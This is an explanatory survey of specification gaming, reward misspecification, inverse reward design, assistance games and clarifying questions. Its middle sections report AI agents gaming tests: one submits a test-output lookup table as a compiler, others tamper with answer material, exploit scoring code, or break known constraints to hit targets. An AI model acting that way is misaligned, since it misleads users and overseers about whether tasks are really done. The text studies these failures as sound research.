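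Suppose the owner gives a reward for reaching the kitchen and expects the robot to go through the hall. The hall and the kitchen are then possible goals, while the living room and the bathroom may be forbidden. But boxes block the hall, and the only other route crosses the living room. The robot asks whether it needs to avoid the living room and whether it needs to pass through the hall. If the answer to both is no, it goes through the living room. If the living room is forbidden, it stops and reports that it can't do the task. It never asks about the bathroom, because it can easily stay out of that room.

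Booth and colleagues found that designers often reward useful steps toward a goal. Designers may also give no reward for something they think is certain to happen. Treating high rewards as goals and low rewards as warnings would be simpler, but it could therefore misidentify what the designer wants.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes. It asked an average of 1.4 to about 14 questions, with the highest average on a grid with 121 squares. An older method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which can't ask questions, violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations, depending on the grid.

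The test conditions favored the algorithm. It had an exact copy of the human model, and a program that knew the right answers took the owner's place. Mechergui and Sreedharan also left out the inference step of inverse reward design, so their comparison with that method is better evidence of the value of asking than of how well the method works.

Tulli and colleagues relax one of these assumptions by letting the robot consider many possible human models. Their robot collects the bottlenecks from all of them and asks first about any it can't reach. In mazes with 64 squares, it needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about every bottleneck.

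They also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked about every possibility and one that asked a single well-chosen question. When asked which they would buy, 37 (69%) picked the robot that asked one question. The preference was clearer in a tour-guide task, where the other robot asked 22 questions, than in an office task, where it asked only five. Participants' answers matched the best way of doing the task only about 68% of the time, which is a concern for both methods because they assume that the user answers every question correctly.

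### Wishes and contracts

In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a device that makes any outcome its owner specifies more likely. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the owner asks for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes, killing her and throwing her body clear. Asking for her to be alive as well would rule out her death, but she could still be left with terrible injuries. Each added condition blocks some bad outcomes and leaves others. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

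In *Expectation Alignment*'s terms, a safe wish must list every state the person would object to, including those they think impossible. Mechergui and Sreedharan avoid writing this list by treating every state outside the person's imagined plan as possibly forbidden until the person says otherwise. This works on a grid with 121 squares, but in a burning building almost everything that could happen is outside the person's plan, and there is no time to ask about it.

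The wish argument depends on the device using no information beyond the wish. A firefighter who heard the same request would not blow up the building. Yudkowsky later clarified in a note added to the essay that the argument is about how much information human values contain, not whether an AI could understand them.

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield consider where the firefighter's extra information comes from. Their 2018 paper *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* compares a reward function to an employment contract. No contract covers every situation, because the parties can't foresee everything, writing more terms costs money, and a court can't check some terms. Contracts still work because law and custom fill the gaps. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even though the contract mentions only boxes.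 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that AI systems will need a similar way to fill gaps, by predicting what a community would regard as acceptable and treating a breach as a real drawback.

They also draw on the economics of pay, where a strong bonus for the measurable part of a job can leave an employer worse off than a flat wage, just as the robot's owner got no tidying by rewarding only sweeping.

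Shared norms would be enough for the bank assistant, since anyone who handles another person's money knows to ask before overdrawing the account. They wouldn't help the tourist, because no norm covers whether a museum visitor wants to see the city centre on the way, so the system still has to ask about personal wishes like this. A human worker also has reasons to respect norms, such as keeping the job or a good reputation. An AI system may have no such reason, even if it can predict exactly what people would object to.

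### Passing the tests without solving the task

Programming is a good place to measure how often systems meet only the letter of a specification, because a test suite is a specification that a computer can check. *SpecBench*, the benchmark with visible and hidden tests, contains 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). For a database, the visible tests check individual operations, such as joining tables or grouping rows, and the hidden tests check combinations of them. The written instructions already require these combinations, and a reference program for each task passes both sets of tests.

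With each of three search strategies, the coding agent Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests but scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on those with more than 25,000 lines, where at least one program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Letting agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

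*SpecBench* counts every such gap as reward hacking, but the programs failed in very different ways. In some, each feature worked alone but didn't share information with the others. An agent could produce the same result by trying to build the whole system and failing. One agent, by contrast, submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of the test inputs and their expected outputs.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) looked at how agents reach a passing result, which tests of the finished code can't show. An automated review of runs by the model Qwen-Turbo flagged 30% for fitting the code to the visible tests and about 4% for tampering with the material that determines the right answers. The first group solved about 52% of their tasks and the second about 47%, compared with 60% for all runs. One possible reason for the lower rates is that the researchers had already secured the environment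 against known exploits. Another is that agents turn to shortcuts mainly on tasks they are already failing.

Training on test results can make the problem worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training in which an automatic checker, or *verifier*, accepts or rejects each answer. An *accepted error* is an answer that the verifier accepts but that fails the intended task. The paper cites models that had to infer a general rule from labelled examples but instead listed each example's label. The verifier accepted these answers because it checked only the labels.

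Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of those that are errors. The reward is p, while the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%, the reward goes up by a third, but correct answers fall from 54% to 48%. Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

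The left side is the correctness lost as errors make up more of the accepted answers, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more answers.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no program can detect accepted errors from the training record alone. Every accepted answer may be right by one standard of correctness while some are wrong by another. The verifier gives the same marks whichever standard is true, so training produces the same record, and no program can determine the true standard from that record alone. For the same reason, no correction based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers.

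The proof covers guarantees that must hold for every possible standard of correctness. A reviewer who knows what a working compiler looks like can rule out many of those standards and would quickly spot the table of test inputs. The information about correctness has to come from somewhere other than the verifier, and Moya and colleagues got it by auditing some of the accepted answers. In their experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward had been rising while correctness fell, and a correction based on the audits reversed this.

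### Understanding the aim and acting on it

The bank assistant may have overdrawn the account because it didn't know the customer would mind, or it may have known and paid anyway because its training rewarded prompt payment. One test is to add the missing condition to the instruction. An assistant that lacked the information will then wait for the salary. Another test is to ask the assistant, before it pays, whether the customer would accept an overdraft. If it says no and pays anyway, it understood the aim but did not act on it.

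The planning examples are all failures of understanding. The tea robot and the museum guide do exactly what someone asked, and no one mentioned good leaves or the city centre in the instructions. A well-chosen question would solve the problem, because both would act on the answer.

The coding failures seem to have different causes. An agent that was told to write a compiler and instead wrote a table of test inputs is very unlikely to have misread the task. When a program's features don't work together, the agent more likely lacked skill than misunderstood the aim or disregarded it, which fits the finding that stronger models have smaller gaps. *The Verification Horizon* counted shortcuts that could have any of these causes, since it recorded what the agents did but not how they understood the task.

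*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of models failing to act on the stated task. Yan and Hewitt trained copies of the same language models on the same prompts, using either a true reward that matched the stated task or a misspecified one that favoured something else. The average rate of reward hacking was 0.87 under the misspecified reward and 0.05 under the true one. In their written reasoning, the models mostly kept to the stated task, even when their final answers went against it.

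The prompts stated the aim, and models trained on the true reward nearly always met it, so a lack of understanding can't explain the difference. The rate of 0.87 doesn't indicate how often ordinary training goes wrong, because Yan and Hewitt designed the misspecified rewards to favour the wrong behaviour. A model's written reasoning also doesn't fully show what produced its answer. The models may have kept to the stated task in their reasoning only because the prompt described it.

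There is less evidence on whether models can recognise that a result isn't what the user wanted. In June 2025, the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes exploited the scoring code in programming tasks. When researchers asked o3 afterwards whether it had followed the user's intentions, it answered that it had not. This answer shows that o3 could make the judgement when asked, but not that it made it while working on the task.

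*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes similar results from ODCV-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents break ethical, legal or safety constraints to meet performance targets. Some agents recognised that they were violating the constraints and went ahead anyway. Asking the user more questions would not have changed what these agents did. Their developers would have to change what training rewards, or check the work against something other than the performance target.

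## Treating a specification as evidence of what is wanted

A system can treat a specification as evidence of what someone wants rather than as the definition of success, as Van Roy's genie could have done with King Midas's wish. The system infers which intended outcomes would have led this person to supply this specification, given the situation they had in mind. If several would have, it treats each as possible.

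### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the principle to reward functions. In its example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She expects the terrain to be only grass and dirt, so she doesn't think about lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive into lava if it encounters any.

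The method starts from an assumption about Alice. The better a reward function makes the robot behave in the environment she is designing for, judged by what she really wants, the more likely she is to write it:

P(r̃ | r) = exp(β × V(r̃, r)) / Σ exp(β × V(r′, r))

Here r̃ is the reward function Alice wrote and r is a candidate for the true reward. V(r̃, r) is the return, measured by r, of a robot that follows r̃ in her training environment. The sum runs over every reward function r′ she could have written, and β reflects how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true reward:

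P(r | r̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r) × P(r)

Suppose the robot starts out 90% sure that Alice doesn't mind lava. The only other possibility it considers is that crossing lava loses her 10 points. Each step loses 1 point either way. Alice could have written a reward that ignores lava or one that penalises it, and she wrote the one that ignores it.

If Alice's training map had no lava, both reward functions would have produced the same route there, so she was equally likely to write either one, whether or not she minds lava. The robot therefore learns nothing from the missing penalty, and its estimate of the chance that she minds lava stays at 10%.

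Now suppose the training map did have lava, with a 5-step route across it and an 8-step detour around it. When β is 1, the formula gives these probabilities.

| What Alice wants | Value of short route | Value of detour | Chance she ignores lava in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind lava | −5 | −8 | 95% |
| Lava costs 10 | −15 | −8 | 0.09% |

If Alice minded lava, she would almost certainly have penalised it, so the missing penalty lowers the chance that she minds it from 10% to about 0.01%. The same reward function supports different conclusions depending on the environment she designed it in.

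A robot that is uncertain about the reward won't necessarily be careful. Suppose its training included no lava, and it must now choose between the short route across lava and the detour. If there is a 10% chance that lava carries a 10-point penalty, the short route has an expected reward of −6 and the detour −8, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to planning with the average of the possible reward functions, which ignores the uncertainty. Their robot instead samples likely reward functions and plans for the worst of them. The worst case is −15 for the short route and −8 for the detour, so it takes the detour.

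Planning for the worst case needs a reference point, because adding the same number of points to every route doesn't change how a reward function ranks the routes, but it can change which reward function looks worst. In the researchers' tests, the best reference point was the average of what the robot would have encountered in training, which makes the robot fall back on familiar behaviour.

On simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava, the robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. This remained true when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a program that classified the terrain, because the program could mistake lava for the target.

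The robot is also cautious about anything else new, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a giant pot of gold. The method needs a candidate reward close to the true one, and it treats the designer's mistakes as random. Real designers make systematic mistakes. For example, Booth and colleagues observed that they habitually score states by how good they seem. No people designed rewards for the experiments that tested the method.

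### Reading instructions in context

Inverse reward design borrows from *pragmatics*, the study of how people infer more from a sentence than its literal meaning. "Some of the apples are red" is true even if all of them are, but listeners usually conclude that some are not, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

A common model of this has two levels. A literal listener who hears "some" gives equal odds to "all" and "some but not all". A speaker chooses words in proportion to how well they inform that listener. If all the apples are red, "all" would make the listener certain and "some" would leave them 50% sure, so the speaker says "some" only a third of the time. If only some are red, "some" is the only true option. A listener who reasons about this speaker therefore gives 75% to "some but not all" after hearing "some".

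A household robot could interpret instructions in the same way. If its owner says "vacuum the living room" when "vacuum the flat" would have been just as easy, they probably don't want the robot to vacuum the bedroom. Silence is harder to interpret because, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes, people often leave out what seems obvious to them. The robot has to know what its owner takes for granted before it can tell whether something they didn't mention is unwanted or required.

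### Assistance games

A reward function or an instruction is a single message, whereas an *assistance game* covers a whole interaction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a Markov decision process with two players, a person and a robot, who both receive the person's reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions in state s, and θ represents what the person wants, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. It always tries to maximise the person's reward, so a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning learns to bring them coffee rather than to seek coffee for itself.

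In one of the paper's examples, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. They make two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each is worth 1. But after seeing two staples, the robot would make 90 more, worth 45.9. After seeing one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better by making one of each, which gives up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. This holds whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

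The person teaches the robot because the two of them share a reward that the robot doesn't know, not because the game rewards teaching directly. For the same reason, the robot can gain from asking a question when the answer would change what it does.

The best strategies take a lot of computation to find. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where earlier work had mostly used ten or fewer. Even so, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes full planning as too slow for a robot to do while operating. The paper gives an exact solution for problems in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step.

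### When the system is wrong about the person

All these methods replace an assumption about the reward with an assumption about the person. Alice's robot judges her reward by the behaviour it would produce on the real training map, but she may be wrong about that map. Suppose the short route crosses lava and she thinks it is clear, so she leaves out a penalty for lava. The robot calculates that her reward leads straight across the lava and concludes that there is only a 1 in 9,400 chance that she minds. Planning for the worst case then helps little, because a sample of likely reward functions will almost never include one that penalises lava.

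The robot could avoid this by judging the reward on the map Alice believed in, much as a belief-aware learner interprets ratings according to what the evaluator thought had happened. The missing penalty would again give it no information, so the 10% doubt would remain. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest learning the person's beliefs about the task to do this. They accept that recovering the person's reward is enough if it makes the robot visit the same states equally often in the task as the person imagines it and in the real one. It isn't enough in cases like their two switches, where the supervisor would reject any reward that worked.

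A robot can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all they notice, although a cheaper, larger packet is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

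Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds with lava. They measured regret as the return a robot lost by using a wrong list of the person's options instead of the correct one. The wrong list always included the best option, but that option was not always available to the person.

| Best option open to the person? | Robot's list of the person's options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
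| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The first two rows cancel out exactly, and Freedman and colleagues proved why. If a person would choose the same thing from list X as from list Y, the regret from assuming X when the truth is Y is equal and opposite to the regret from assuming Y when the truth is X. The expected regret is therefore zero if both mistakes are equally likely. An error can help by making the robot more confident in something that happens to be true.

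The last row contains the worst failures, with a regret of up to 24.7. In one of them, the person has only two routes, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's model wrongly includes shorter routes with less lava. Compared with those, the person's choice is the worst possible, so the robot infers that they like long journeys and lava, when they actually dislike both.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since that makes the worst case less likely. It isn't a complete solution, because the robot's list was already too long in the peanut example. It was also too long in a test where the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and the robot's regret was 0.67. In the other tests, the researchers chose the lists at random,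 so the averages don't show how often real people's blind spots cause harm.

Assistance games add the possibility that the person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if the robot is wrong about this. Suppose a robot sees someone walk on the pavement and wants to know whether walking on the grass is allowed. A *literal* person who may use the grass picks either surface at random, while a *pedagogic* person who may use it walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and assumes the person is literal, the probability falls to a third. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability falls to zero, so when a literal person who may use the grass happens to choose the pavement, the robot becomes certain that grass is forbidden.

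Milli and Dragan proved that wrongly assuming that someone is teaching is never better than wrongly assuming that they aren't. Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a person H and a robot R share, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot responds in the best way to the kind of person it assumes it is working with. The middle one holds because a person who tries to teach a literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't try to teach it.

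Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or penalised. Some participants knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus if the learner did well. Even from these teachers, the literal robot inferred the rewards slightly better than the pedagogic robot, though the difference was not significant. This may be partly because people teach differently, as the teaching model fit only 70% of the teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mix of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Milli and Dragan say this explains only part of the result.

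A model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately can be worse at inferring what they want. Milli and Dragan construct an example of this, which depends on the robot initially treating two goals as equally likely although one is twice as common in the data. The less accurate model of behaviour happens to compensate for that mistake.

### Asking the person

A system that asks what someone wants has less need to guess how they think. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether language models ask and whether the answers help. They generated 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five standard domains, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. Each simulated person had two to six goals, but the robot received only some of them. For example, a person might want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4 and block 2 in the robot's hand, while the robot's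 instructions mentioned only block 5.

They also gave the person false beliefs about the starting situation and a plan that would work only if those beliefs were true. The language model received the real situation, the person's false beliefs and the plan, and had to list all the person's goals. In the first experiment, it answered directly. In the second, it first wrote questions, which were answered by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, that had access to all the goals.

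In the first experiment, none of the four models' responses contained a question. But the prompt included an instruction to give a final answer in a fixed format, so this is weak evidence about how the models behave in ordinary conversation. The table shows the share of hidden goals that two of the models recovered with the first of the prompt's two wordings.

| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with questions |
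|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 33% | 66% | 44% | 47% |
| Childsnack | 49% | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Driverlog | 37% | 52% | 66% | 57% |
| Rovers | 48% | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Satellite | 30% | 37% | 55% | 51% |

Asking helped Gemma in every domain but made Qwen worse in four out of five. With the second wording, Gemma again improved in every domain, and Qwen improved in four, though by only one point in two of them. Gemma asked about two questions per problem and Qwen about four, so asking more questions doesn't explain why Gemma benefited more. Mistral rose from 33% to 46% in Blocksworld, the only domain where it finished most of its runs. Llama finished too few runs for a useful comparison.

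Finding some of the hidden goals is easier than finding all of them without adding others. In Blocksworld, the share of problems in which Gemma found exactly the right goals rose from 18% to 55% after it asked questions. In Satellite, it rose only from 8% to 9%. Both models also added unwanted goals more often after asking questions. Gemma did so in 33% of its answers, up from 17%, and Qwen in 36%, up from 11%. A robot that acted on these lists would spend effort on things nobody wanted, and might do damage.

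Using DeepSeek to simulate the user limits what the experiment can show. DeepSeek often listed the hidden goals, so the model could copy them without having to infer anything. Sometimes it gave false information, such as saying that the robot's goal list was complete. Real people would rarely recite every goal on request, and some of their mistakes would be different. The researchers also compared slightly different sets of problems with and without questions, because some runs timed out.

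Assistants in everyday use do ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped work on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. A language model sorted the sessions into these categories. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so these figures don't show that its questions improved the results.

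### Checking a reward against someone's rankings

A designer can also ask someone to rank examples of behaviour, then check whether a proposed reward function ranks them in the same order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure the agreement with a *trajectory alignment coefficient*:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only by the reward function, and Y is the number tied only by the person. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

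In their driving example, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. A car that completes 90% of its trips safely and crashes on the other 10% averages 4, so the reward function ranks it above a parked car. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The coefficient can be computed without a true reward for comparison. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it, as long as the behaviours being compared start from the same distribution of situations. But it counts every pair equally, even though the only disagreement in the driving example is over whether to accept a 10% chance of crashing. It also can't detect a loophole that appears in none of the ranked examples.

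Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, using the hungry, thirsty agent task that many of Booth and colleagues' participants had failed. Each participant received a ranking of 12 runs and chose between pairs of reward functions. Participants who saw only the reward functions picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and to 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the workload 3.19 with the reward functions alone, 1.96 with the coefficients, and 1.83 with the coefficients and chart.

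The improvement is large, but the ranking came from the task's own score, so it contained no human errors. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient could mislead designers if a stakeholder's rankings don't reflect the stakeholder's beliefs. Producing the rankings also takes time, which the study didn't count.

### What questions and reinterpretation cost

Questions take up the user's time, and asking more of them doesn't always improve the work. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), agents questioned a simulated user before starting software tasks. Their performance often levelled off or declined as they asked more questions, because irrelevant or unusable answers offset whatever they learned from the additional questions.

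A good question from an assistant can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked about preferences, for instance whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Some of its recommendations followed those preferences but broke a stated requirement, such as the one-week deadline.

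People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. The assistant's replies came from a prepared set and two out of three contained a mistake, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real assistants cause such errors. It does suggest that satisfaction is a poor test of whether questions helped, since people were more satisfied but missed more mistakes.

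A system that reinterprets an instruction without asking may also guess wrong. Suppose the bank's customer knows that paying the rent today will overdraw the account, and wants it paid anyway. If the assistant infers that the customer would mind the overdraft and delays the payment until their salary arrives, it overrides a deliberate choice. Wrong guesses are harder to spot in well-cited answers, such as those from the literature-searching agents that Wen and colleagues tested. The researchers warn that someone doing medical or policy research could draw conclusions that don't apply to their situation.

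Reinterpretation also makes a system harder to predict. Two robots with Alice's reward function can take different routes across the same ground if one assumes that she designed it on a map with lava and the other assumes a map without. If her training map had lava, assuming that she is a careless designer (β = 0.1 instead of 1) raises the robot's estimate of the chance that she minds lava from 0.01% to about 6%. Neither assumption is written in the reward function, so Alice can't tell from reading it what the robot will do. If something goes wrong, she also has to find out whether she wrote the wrong reward or the robot misread it.
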